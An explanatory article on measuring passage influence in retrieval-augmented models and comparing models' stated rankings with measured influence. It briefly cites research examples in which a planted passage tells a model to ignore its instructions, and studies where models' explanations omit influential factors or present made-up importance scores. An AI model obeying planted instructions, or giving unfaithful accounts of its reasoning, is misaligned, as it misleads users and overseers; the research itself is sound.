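The citation and similarity methods need only the run that produces the answer. Self-assessment adds one call, and testing passages separately takes one call per passage.

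### How well the scores predict correct answers

Saleminezhad and colleagues tested TUG on five question-answering datasets with three small models. They measured the Spearman correlation between the set's score S and whether the answer was correct. A correlation of 1 means that the two orderings match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The table shows the average over the five datasets, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. For comparison, they used traditional measures such as MRR, which depends on how high the first relevant passage appears in the retrieved list.

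| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.448 (0.377–0.617) | 0.378 (0.283–0.503) | 0.402 (0.218–0.630) |
| UDCG | 0.448 (0.372–0.593) | 0.349 (0.221–0.453) | 0.391 (0.235–0.597) |
| TUG-Sem | 0.454 (0.372–0.622) | 0.410 (0.322–0.539) | 0.406 (0.236–0.608) |
| TUG-Self | 0.483 (0.401–0.661) | 0.400 (0.337–0.516) | 0.422 (0.276–0.630) |
| TUG-Cite | 0.641 (0.539–0.830) | 0.598 (0.538–0.704) | 0.600 (0.421–0.734) |
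| TUG-Role | 0.638 (0.530–0.783) | 0.462 (0.296–0.595) | 0.567 (0.413–0.710) |

TUG-Cite had the highest correlation in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and TUG-Role in the other three. The self-scores did only slightly better than MRR on average, and about as well as TUG-Sem, which compares texts without asking the model about its reliance on the passages. But unlike MRR, the self-scores don't need labels marking which passages are relevant.

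The paper describes a set-up with ten retrieved passages, but several of its main results for Llama match those it later gives for five. The number of passages matters because TUG-Cite's correlation peaked at three or five, depending on the dataset, and generally fell as more were added.

The citations and the role labels didn't always agree. Of the passages the model cited, it labelled 84.4% as support and 12.4% as background or irrelevant, with the rest unclassified. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a model can cite a passage to reject it. The retriever's top passage also received a larger share of the citations when the model was asked for roles (33.0%) than when it wasn't (26.5%). The citation counts can't show whether the model used its passages differently or reported the same use differently.

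### Why a good predictor may still give a wrong ranking

The correlations show that TUG can help predict whether an answer is right, but not that its scores identify the passages that produced the answer. Because S is an average, swapping two passages' scores, along with their weights, leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model relied on C and ignored B. S would be the same whether C scored 0.9 and B scored 0.1 or the reverse, as long as the weights were swapped too. The ranking could therefore be completely wrong without changing the correlation.

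Correctness is also a poor test of influence, because a passage that misleads the model has still influenced it. An accurate report should give that passage a high score, but a high score on a wrong answer lowers the correlation, so the test can penalise faithful reporting. It can also reward a post-rationalised citation, which improves the correlation if the answer is correct.

*CUE-R* adds that altering a retrieved passage can change the model's reasoning, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, without changing whether the answer is correct. Checking only correctness can therefore miss a passage's effect. Saleminezhad and colleagues leave the causal contribution of individual passages to future work.

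### How much comes from abstaining

TUG-Cite's lead over the self-scores may come partly from how it treats abstentions, so it doesn't by itself show that citations are the more truthful report. TUG-Cite has a gate that reduces or removes credit when the model abstains, and an abstention can't match the reference answer. If the gate removes all credit, every abstention scores zero and counts as incorrect, which produces a correlation between score and correctness whatever the model cites. The formulas for the self-scores and for similarity have no such gate.

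A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Replace TUG-Cite with a flag that is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. Let p be the share of questions it answers correctly and a the share it answers at all. If abstentions never count as correct, the correlation between the flag and correctness is:

√[p(1 − a) / (a(1 − p))]

Trappolini and colleagues report the shares needed for this calculation on the same five datasets. In one of their tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.5% of questions correctly, abstained on 15.9% and got 10.6% wrong. These figures give a correlation of 0.72 for a flag that contains no information about any passage. The same calculation gives 0.61 for Mistral-7B and 0.49 for Gemma-3-4B. TUG-Cite's averages for the three models, in the same order, were 0.64, 0.60 and 0.60.

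The comparison shows that abstention alone can produce correlations of this size, but not how much of TUG-Cite's result abstention explains. In that test, the researchers had used relevance labels to pick the best five of 25 retrieved passages, so the models abstained at different rates than they would have in the TUG experiments.

The results across datasets also suggest that abstention partly explains TUG-Cite's lead over the self-scores. For Mistral and Gemma, the lead was by far the largest on NoMIRACL, a dataset built to test whether models abstain when they don't have the answer. The correlations there were 0.704 for TUG-Cite and 0.337 for the self-scores with Mistral, and 0.683 and 0.276 with Gemma. But for Llama the lead was largest on TriviaQA, so abstention may not be the whole explanation.

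Saleminezhad and colleagues don't report results for TUG-Cite without its gate. They could separate the gate's effect from that of the citations by computing one correlation for the gate alone and another for the citations on only the questions the model answered. Applying the same gate to the self-scores would make it fairer to compare what the model cites with what it says it relied on.

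## How a passage's influence on an answer is measured

To check a stated ranking, researchers need a second ranking that doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself. They usually get one by changing which passages are in the prompt and recording what happens to the answer. The basic quantity is:

v(S) = P(a | q, S)

Here a is the answer the model gave when it had all the passages, and S is any selection of those passages. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) feed the model this original answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time for each selection, and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. They use the same answer each time, rather than having the model write a new one, so that results from different selections can be compared. Each selection takes one run of the model.

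Outside users who can't see a model's token probabilities can have it answer again and check whether the answer changes, as Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024) did in *RAGE Against the Machine*. Probabilities can reveal smaller effects, but they apply to one exact wording. If removing a passage makes the model more likely to write "It opened in 1931" than "1931", v falls even though the answer means the same thing.

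Suppose the bridge prompt gives these values for the answer "1931":

| Passages in the prompt | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 |
| A, or B, or both | 0.7 |
| C with A, with B, or with both | 0.9 |

The model has only weak information about the year from its training. Passages A and B each give the year, so having both adds nothing beyond having one. Passage C reduces the model's uncertainty about which bridge the question refers to.

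### Removing or adding one passage

Leave-one-out measures how far the probability falls when one passage is missing:

LOO(i) = v(D) − v(D without i)

Measuring k passages takes k + 1 runs, so ten passages take 11. In the bridge example, A and B, the two passages that contain the year, each score 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which means they had no influence by this measure. C scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

The opposite test starts from an empty prompt and adds one passage:

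gain(i) = v(i alone) − v(none)

It also takes k + 1 runs. A and B each score 0.5 and C scores 0.1, so the order reverses.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how each test fails. In the first, a model is asked when a television series returns. One passage gives the date, and another, planted by an attacker, tells the model to ignore its instructions and output that same date. Leave-one-out can miss both passages because removing either one changes little while the other is still there. In the second, one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie, so both may get a low score when the model is given them separately.

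### Averaging over combinations

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with both problems by testing a passage in every possible company. Imagine adding the passages one at a time and crediting each with the change in v when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders in which they could arrive:

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
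|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.167 |

The arrival order only determines which passages are present at each step. In the prompt itself, they can keep their original positions. An equivalent formula goes through the selections S that don't contain passage i:

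φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the passages in S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only measure that has all four properties listed in *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025). The scores add up to the total effect of all the passages. Two passages that always make the same difference get the same score, and a passage that never makes a difference gets zero. If v is the sum of two quantities, each passage's score for v is the sum of its scores for those quantities. In the bridge example, the Shapley values add up to 0.7, which is how much the three passages together raised the probability. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.2, and the single-passage gains add up to 1.1.

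The drawback is that an exact calculation needs v for every selection, which takes 2ᵏ runs: 8 for three passages, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample. One method draws random arrival orders and averages the credits. With ten passages, 20 random orders take at most 182 runs, because all orders share the empty and the full prompt. Randl and colleagues instead fit the values to at most ten selections per document, or 100 for ten documents.

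Wang and colleagues object to averaging all of a passage's contributions. The passage about Alice and Bob contributes a lot when the one about Bob and Charlie is already present and little when it isn't, so the average lowers its score. Their method averages only the largest contributions, such as the top fifth. This makes it easier to find passages that matter in combination, but the score then measures how much a passage adds when combined with the passages that suit it best, not how much it adds on average.

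TracLLM also needs fewer runs on long prompts because it scores groups of passages first. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats this until each group holds one passage. In one test, it found 89% of the false passages planted in an attack.

MaxShapley avoids repeated runs of the generator by measuring something else. Patel and colleagues designed it to divide payments among publishers whose pages a search engine uses. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A set of sources is then worth:

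U(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ × (highest support score for point j among the sources in S)

The weight wⱼ reflects the point's importance. With this formula, a program can sort the scores and compute exact Shapley values in a number of steps roughly proportional to k log k for each point. The resulting rankings had a Kendall correlation (explained below) above 0.5 with rankings from brute-force Shapley values, and computing them used less than 6% of the tokens that brute force needed. But the brute-force values also came from a language model's judgments of answer quality. MaxShapley measures support, so a passage the generator ignored can still receive credit.

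### Fitting a simple model to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate all the scores at once from random removals. Their method, also called ContextCite, keeps or drops each source with probability one half, records v, and repeats this, typically 32 times. It then looks for weights that predict the results:

logit v(S) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if source i is in S and 0 otherwise, b is a constant, and wᵢ is the influence score of source i. The logit, log(v / (1 − v)), stretches probabilities from the range 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, which suits a linear formula better. The fitting procedure, LASSO, minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty:

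Σ (errors)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, so the fit is sparse. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 99. For ten passages, though, leave-one-out needs fewer runs.

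Fitting all eight bridge selections without the penalty gives A and B a weight of 1.32 each and C a weight of 1.15. The order is the same as with Shapley values, but the gap is narrower, partly because a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 counts for more on the logit scale.

The linear formula assumes that each source adds a fixed amount regardless of which others are present. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this assumption to fail when many sources contain the same information, because the answer then changes only if all of them are removed. They suggest setting aside a few removals and checking whether the weights predict their effects. They also tested ContextCite on answers whose cause was known, by planting an instruction that changed the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time. This is an easy case, however, because a single source determines the answer.

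### Estimating influence from attention

As a language model writes each token, components called attention heads assign weights to all the earlier tokens. The model computes these weights anyway, so if they tracked influence, using them to measure it would take very little extra computation. In the ContextCite experiments, the average weight over all heads did almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

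Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that some heads are informative and others are not. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head h:

score(i) = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from head h to passage i)

AT2 fits the coefficients θₕ on 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals in each, by choosing the values that best predict the effects of those removals. This takes about 64,000 runs, once for each model. Scoring the sources of a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite needs 32 runs per answer, so AT2 takes less computation overall after about 2,000 answers. AT2 predicted the effects of removals about as well as a separate linear model fitted to many removals for each answer, even for a Phi model whose average attention predicted them poorly.

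*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to classifiers built from language models, which choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. The method is trained on leave-one-out scores and uses attention at the last few positions of the prompt, not just the final one. It adds 2–7% to the classifier's running time. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence, and ContextCite with 128 removals took 68 to 88 times as long.

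On 3,279 questions for which people had marked the relevant evidence, Jevidence ranked a marked sentence or table row first 90.3% of the time with the largest classifier. ContextCite with 128 removals did so 86.4% of the time, leave-one-out 78.4% and AT2 54.9%. The test measures agreement with people about which evidence is relevant, which was Cheng and colleagues' goal. It doesn't measure influence on the classifier's answer, so Jevidence could beat the leave-one-out scores it had learned from.

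When removing a single marked item noticeably changed the answer's probability, Jevidence led leave-one-out by about one point with this classifier. It led by 20 to 30 points on the other questions, but the classifier could answer some of those without the document. A measure of influence should find little in those cases, so a low score for leave-one-out isn't necessarily a mistake. Jevidence shows that attention can locate relevant text quickly, but these results don't establish that it measures influence better than removal does. They also don't cover models that write out their answers.

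### Comparing a stated ranking with a measured one

Kendall's tau-b compares two rankings one pair of passages at a time. Let P be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, Q the number they put in opposite orders, and N the total number of pairs, k(k − 1)/2. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. Then:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

The rank correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. In the bridge example, the model ranked the passages A, B, C. Leave-one-out puts C first and ties A with B. The two rankings disagree about A and C and about B and C, so the correlation is −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82. Shapley values tie A with B and put C last. This agrees with the model's ranking on both of those pairs, so the correlation is +0.82.

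The same stated ranking gets the worst possible score against leave-one-out and the best possible score against Shapley values. A strict ranking can't reach −1 or +1 against either measure because it can't express the tie between A and B.

The Spearman correlation converts both lists to ranks, gives tied passages the average of their ranks, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The further apart a passage's two ranks are, the more it lowers the correlation. Here it gives −0.87 and +0.87.

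With so few passages, high agreement can easily happen by chance. A random order of three passages matches a given strict order one time in six, so a meaningful result requires many questions. Both correlations also count differences that may be meaningless. Randl and colleagues found that generators used documents in an almost all-or-nothing way, with a consistently high Shapley score for a relevant document and scores clustered near zero for the irrelevant ones. The order within that cluster may be mostly noise, but it affects the correlation as much as the order at the top.

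Top-k overlap is the fraction of the model's top k passages that are also in the measured top k, regardless of order. For k = 2, the stated ranking scores 1 against Shapley values but 0.5 against leave-one-out, where C takes one of the top two places and either A or B takes the other.

The omission rate is the share of influential passages that the model leaves out of its list. It is useful when a model names only some of its passages, and it requires a threshold for what counts as influential. Suppose the model lists only A and B, and the threshold is 0.1. C is the only influential passage by leave-one-out, so the omission rate is 100%. All three are influential by Shapley values, so the rate is 33%. If the threshold is 0.2, C no longer counts under Shapley values and the rate falls to zero. Randl and colleagues set their threshold relative to the number of documents, counting a document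 as relevant to the answer if it receives more than 1.5 times an equal share of the positive scores.

### Why there is no single true ranking

Testing the measures' predictions does not settle which measure is right, because the result can depend on how many sources are removed. One test in the ContextCite paper removes the k sources that a measure ranks highest and records the drop in the log-probability of the answer. For k = 1 in the bridge example, leave-one-out does better, because it removes C, which produces a drop of 0.25, while Shapley values lead to removing A or B, which produces no drop. For k = 2, Shapley values do better, because they lead to removing both A and B, which produces a drop of 1.10, while leave-one-out removes C and one of the others, and the drop is still 0.25.

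Another test adds up the scores of the passages in each selection and checks whether the totals rank the selections in the same order as v. Over all eight bridge selections, the Spearman correlation is 0.57 for leave-one-out and 0.81 for Shapley values. But it is also 0.81 for the single-passage gains, which the Alice example shows can be badly misleading. The test also gives every selection equal weight. Someone studying the prompt the model actually received may care more about the effect of small changes to it than about the effect of removing most of it.

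The methods rank the passages differently because each measures something different, and a ranking can be called true only once it is clear what it should measure. Removing C would lower the answer's probability most, while A or B would raise it most on its own. Shapley values divide the credit for the whole rise in probability among the passages. Rorseth and colleagues look for the smallest set of sources whose removal changes the answer. In the bridge example, removing any one passage leaves the probability at 0.7 or more. Removing A and B together lowers it to 0.3, where another answer could overtake "1931". A ranking of single passages cannot show that the answer needs one of A and B but not both.

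*CUE-R* shows that real passages interact too. For 51 HotpotQA questions where the search had found at least two supporting passages, it removed two of those passages, first separately and then together. With Qwen-3 8B, the F1 score, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference, fell by 0.205 and 0.186 after the single removals and by 0.493 after the joint one.

Most of that gap doesn't come from interaction. If one question depends entirely on the first passage and another entirely on the second, removing either passage ruins one answer and removing both ruins two, without any interaction between the passages. The joint removal did more harm than the worse of the two single removals in only 19.6% of the questions. The clearest cases of interaction are the seven questions (13.7%) where neither removal did any harm alone but the two together did. In one of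 them, the model had to identify a book series from an article about the series and another about one of its books. Either article was enough, but with both removed the model named the wrong series. Leave-one-out would have given both articles a score of zero. The sample is small, but it shows that the pattern of A and B in the bridge example also occurs in practice.

### Side effects of removing text

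Removing text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John, which makes the last sentence false. Whole passages usually depend on each other less than neighbouring sentences do, but a passage taken from the middle of a document may still depend on the one before it.

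*CUE-R* points out that removing a passage also shortens the prompt and shifts the model's attention among the remaining passages. One alternative is to swap the passage for another on a similar topic that doesn't support the answer. In the main *CUE-R* experiment, with 200 questions, Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% correctly with the original passages, 28.5% after a removal and 27.0% after a swap. Shortening the prompt therefore probably doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy, though a substitute passage can also distract the model. AT2 leaves the text in place and blocks the model's attention to it, but the model still can't see Charlie's name, so it's still unclear who "He" is.

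A document's influence also depends on its position in the prompt. Rorseth and colleagues asked Llama 2 who was the best of three tennis players, using documents that ranked them by different criteria. The model chose Roger Federer, but when they moved the first document to second place and kept all the others, the model chose Novak Djokovic. Influence scores therefore apply to one ordering of the documents, and a document that scores high in first place might score low in the middle.

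Text that the model has already written can hide a passage's influence. For example, a model might write "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite scores each sentence with the earlier ones held fixed, so the second may appear to depend on no source, because the birth year is in the first. The same problem arises when a model reasons before answering. If the reasoning contains "1931" and stays in the prompt, removing passage A may have no visible effect. Researchers can let the model reason again after each removal, which takes more computation and adds random variation, or they can treat the reasoning steps as sources, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do with AT2. Treating the steps as sources shows which steps the answer relied on, but not which passages led to those steps.

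### Influence is not improvement

All the formulas above follow the answer the model gave, whether or not it was right. To measure how much a passage improves the answer, v has to use the correct answer a* instead:

improvement(i) = P(a* | q, D) − P(a* | q, D without i)

If the model answered correctly, this measure equals the leave-one-out score. If it answered incorrectly, the two can have opposite signs, for example when the model copies a wrong year from a passage.

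Influence can also be negative. If the model answers "1931" even though one passage gives 1934, removing that passage makes "1931" more likely, so the passage's score is below zero. Researchers have to decide whether to rank such a passage near the top because it had a strong effect, or at the bottom because it made the answer less likely.

*CUE-R* compares answers with a reference, so its results measure improvement. They also suggest that some supporting passages made answers worse. On average, removing both passages lowered the score by at most 0.046 more than the worse single removal did, so the worse single removal must have lowered it by at least 0.447. That is more than the average drops from the two single removals combined (0.205 + 0.186 = 0.391), which is possible only if removing a supporting passage sometimes raised the score.

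Influence scores can still help improve answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions, then answer them again using only the sources that ContextCite had scored highest. The second answers were better on both datasets they tried. They attribute this to the model sometimes finding the right sources but misreading them because of irrelevant text nearby. Keeping only the highest-scoring sources would not correct an answer that relied on the wrong ones.

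## Whether stated rankings match measured influence

In a direct test, a model would answer a question from several passages and rank all of them, and researchers would compare that ranking with leave-one-out scores or Shapley values. No published study appears to do this for full rankings and report how closely the two orders agree. The available experiments each differ from this design in some way. In some, models rank facts about a client or a case instead of passages. In others, models rank passages, but researchers check the ranking against usefulness, not influence. In a few, researchers remove passages but compare the results only with citations.

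### Ranking the factors behind a decision

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested whether models' stated rankings matched measured influence, but the models ranked factors in a decision instead of passages. In one task, models read 100 invented client profiles and recommended one of 13 financial advisors for each client. Each profile had 18 fields, such as age, income and financial goals. In the other task, models rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky segments, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data. With every decision, the model named the three factors that had influenced it most, in order.

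The researchers scored each factor f in two ways, with three trials for each:

necessity of f = share of trials in which changing f alone changes the decision

sufficiency of f = share of trials in which f alone is enough to keep the decision

To measure necessity, they swapped a client's field for the valid value most different from the original, or deleted a risky segment from the prompt. To measure sufficiency, they hid the client's other 17 fields or deleted the other risky segments. The necessity test is much like leave-one-out, and the sufficiency test is similar to testing a passage alone.

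The table shows the mean Spearman correlation between the order in which a model listed its three factors and the factors' scores. Four of the eight models counted in the paper are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Advisor, necessity | Advisor, sufficiency | Prompt risk, necessity | Prompt risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
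| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Mean | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

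Random orders would average zero, so the advisor rankings contain some information. But they averaged less than 0.5, which is the score for a correct list of three with two neighbours swapped.

Some of the shortfall comes from the measurements. With three trials, a factor's score can take only four values, so ties probably lower the correlations. The two measures, necessity and sufficiency, also differ from each other. For the three named factors, the correlation between them was between 0.18 and 0.35 in the advisor task and between 0.38 and 0.87 in the prompt task, depending on the model. Under the instructions, each model had to consider both whether the outcome would change if a factor were different and whether the factor alone would determine it, then merge these two criteria into one list. In the advisor task, that list matched each measure about as closely as the measures matched each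 other, or slightly better.

The scores also depend on how strongly the researchers changed a factor. In a side test on prompt risk with two Claude models, the top-ranked factor had a necessity score of 0.706 when they replaced its segment with a different kind of risk. When they used another example of the same kind of risk, the scores for the three ranks were 0.311, 0.331 and 0.307, and no longer followed the ranking. Replacing a passage with a close paraphrase would likewise reveal much less about its influence than removing it.

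### Missing factors

A ranking can be in the right order and still leave out an important factor. Pawar and colleagues compared the weakest of the three factors the model named with the strongest factor it didn't name. In the advisor task, the unnamed factor scored higher on necessity in 57.6% of responses and higher on sufficiency in 58.1%. In the prompt task, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%.

Part of the difference between the tasks comes from how many items the model could miss. A client profile has 15 fields left after the model names three, while a prompt has at most four risky segments. Taking the highest of 15 noisy scores also makes an apparent omission likely, because one field may score high by chance.

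Chance is probably not the whole explanation, because the unnamed fields had high average scores. The strongest unnamed field had a mean necessity of 0.698, compared with 0.731, 0.583 and 0.482 for the fields ranked first, second and third. It scored higher than all three on sufficiency. The three strongest unnamed fields averaged 0.561 for necessity, compared with 0.584 for the three the model named. A model that reliably picked the top three would have produced a wider gap, unless many fields mattered about equally.

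The models' stated rankings matched measured influence much better on average across clients than for individual clients. How often the models named a field correlated at 0.903 with its average necessity and 0.808 with its average sufficiency. The rankings seem to reflect a field's usual importance more closely than its importance for a particular client. Different models also ranked the factors they had in common in similar orders, as would be expected if their rankings reflected the same general pattern of importance. The corresponding correlations for prompt risk were lower, at 0.690 and 0.500. The models named attempts to bypass safety rules more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating.

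### Reasoning effort and fixed names

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors but not rank them. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In the prompt task, it fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The correlations in the table did not improve as steadily. In the advisor task, they rose with low-effort reasoning, but the correlation with necessity fell again at high effort. Reasoning can change how the model decides as well as how it reports the decision, so these figures don't show that the model became better at observing the same process.

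A comparison of two Claude models also showed that the one better at choosing factors was worse at ordering them. In the advisor task, Opus 4.6 left out a factor with higher necessity in 51% of responses and Sonnet 5 in 64%, but Sonnet 5 ordered the factors it named much more accurately.

Before the main experiment, Pawar and colleagues compared 13 ways of asking for the list. Twelve let the model describe factors in its own words, and one made it choose from a fixed list of names. When they repeated each query with free wording, 92.9% of the three positions changed in the advisor task and 85.8% in the prompt task. With fixed names, 23.5% and 24.0% changed. Much of the improvement may come from no longer counting paraphrases as changes. Passage rankings usually have this advantage already, because the passages are numbered in the prompt, but a stable list may still be wrong. In four further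 prompts, they asked the model to imagine changed inputs, break the decision into parts, combine several attempts or criticise its own list. None consistently brought the rankings closer to measured necessity.

A small pilot tested full rankings from GPT-5.4 without reasoning, using 40 cases from each task. In the advisor task, mean necessity fell from 0.359 at third place to 0.208 at fourth, so the order was roughly right on average. Yet in 55.0% of responses, some factor below third place scored higher than the weakest of the top three. In the prompt task, mean necessity was higher at fourth place (0.667) than at third (0.202). The pilot covered few cases and only one model, so it is mainly a reason to be wary of the lower places in a long ranking.

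### Explanations and causal effects

Other studies compare what a model mentions in a written explanation with what changes its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used a second model to list the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms or a person's income, and to rewrite the question with one concept removed or altered. They collected 50 responses to each version. They measured the concept's causal effect by how much the distribution of answers changed, then compared that effect with how often the explanations presented the concept as a reason.

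On questions designed to reveal social bias, the correlation between stated rankings and measured influence was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On medical exam questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. These models are old, and the estimates are imprecise because there were only 30 questions of each type. The 90% interval for GPT-4o on the medical questions runs from 0.05 to 0.65.

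One medical question describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food in hospital. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept did (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Passage C in the bridge example could be left out of a model's ranking in the same way, because it affects the answer but doesn't contain the year.

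Agreement tends to look better when researchers average over many decisions. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared how often models gave each hotel attribute as a reason with how much it affected their recommendations. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the influence but appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. Brand appeared in 55% of one model's reasons but accounted for only 2.0% of the influence. The position result matters for RAG because moving a document can change the answer, and a passage ranking cannot show that a passage mattered because it came first.

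Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models to choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most in each choice. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to 400 of these problems for each theme and model setting, then used it to infer the deciding attribute in new ones. The statistical model predicted 80.4% of the new choices. The attribute the language model named matched the inferred one 61.0% of the time.

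A mismatch might mean that the statistical model was wrong, so the researchers checked by removing attributes. When the statistical model and the language model's report identified different attributes, removing the one the statistical model inferred reversed 59.2% of choices, compared with 36.0% for the one the language model named. The language models' reports were therefore less accurate in these cases, but still informative.

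In a new conversation, Freedman and Toni also had the same language models score the importance of each attribute without choosing between the options. The top-scoring attribute matched the inferred one 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute the models named when they chose, so making the choice gave them no clear advantage in explaining it.

A correct answer isn't a good sign that the explanation is faithful. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) measured whether the same input words drove a model's answer and its explanation. The Spearman correlations ranged from about 0.05 to 0.32 and differed only slightly and inconsistently between correct and incorrect answers.

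### General knowledge or self-knowledge

Models that report which factors usually matter will often be right, even without access to how they reached a particular decision. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far general knowledge goes when self-knowledge cannot help. Three language models named the four most important of 24 factors behind a loan prediction made by a different, conventional model. Without worked examples, their lists shared between 6.4% and 23.3% of their factors with the measured top four. Picking four factors at random would give 16.7%, so some of the lists were worse than chance.

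When given a ranking to copy, the same models got one name wrong in 3,000 outputs. Without examples, GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ranked all 24 factors every time, so a complete list is not evidence that its order is right. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models how they had scored the importance of factors in matching database records, and in several replies the models themselves described the scores as "illustrative placeholders".

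The best evidence that models have some self-knowledge comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on example choices by 100 fictional people, each choosing between products of one kind, such as flats. Each person's choices depended on five attributes with random weights, which never appeared in the training text. The models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, without seeing their own choices.

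The reported weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights inferred from the models' choices. Without this training, the original models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights, so common sense can't explain the result. For preferences the models already had, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. Further training raised the correlations for both trained and existing preferences to between 0.70 and 0.75.

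These reports describe lasting preferences that training had stored in the model. A passage ranking has to describe the effect of text the model may be reading for the first time, and that effect can change with the question or the other passages. A model could therefore report its preferences fairly well and still rank passages poorly. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected at all, since training may have taught them the choices and the matching descriptions together.

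### Ranking passages by usefulness

Zhang and colleagues had models rank actual passages. Their benchmark, SpecUBench, covers six question-answering datasets, with 20 retrieved passages per question. It tests whether each of four models can identify the passages that are useful to it. A passage is useful to a model if the model answers more accurately when given only that passage. The models ranked the passages in words, with or without first drafting an answer. The researchers also ranked passages by the probability of the draft answer given each passage alone and, separately, by the model's attention to each passage while answering. The table shows the average score on a 100-point measure that is higher when useful passages are near the top of the first five.

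| Ranking method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever's original order | 52.3 | 52.1 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| Attention weights | 38.2 | 44.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Probability of the draft answer | 61.3 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| Stated ranking, no draft | 58.9 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| Stated ranking, with draft | 60.4 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 64.0 |

Stated rankings with a draft did best for the three Qwen models and came second for Llama. Attention did worst, below even the retriever's order. This is compatible with the success of AT2, which aimed to predict the effect of removals. A model may also attend to a passage that confirms information the model already has, though such a passage has no utility by this definition.

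The rankings had some practical value. Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it answered from the five passages it had ranked highest (60.8%) than from the retriever's top five (58.1%). Llama's accuracy was 59.1% with its own top five and 57.5% with the retriever's.

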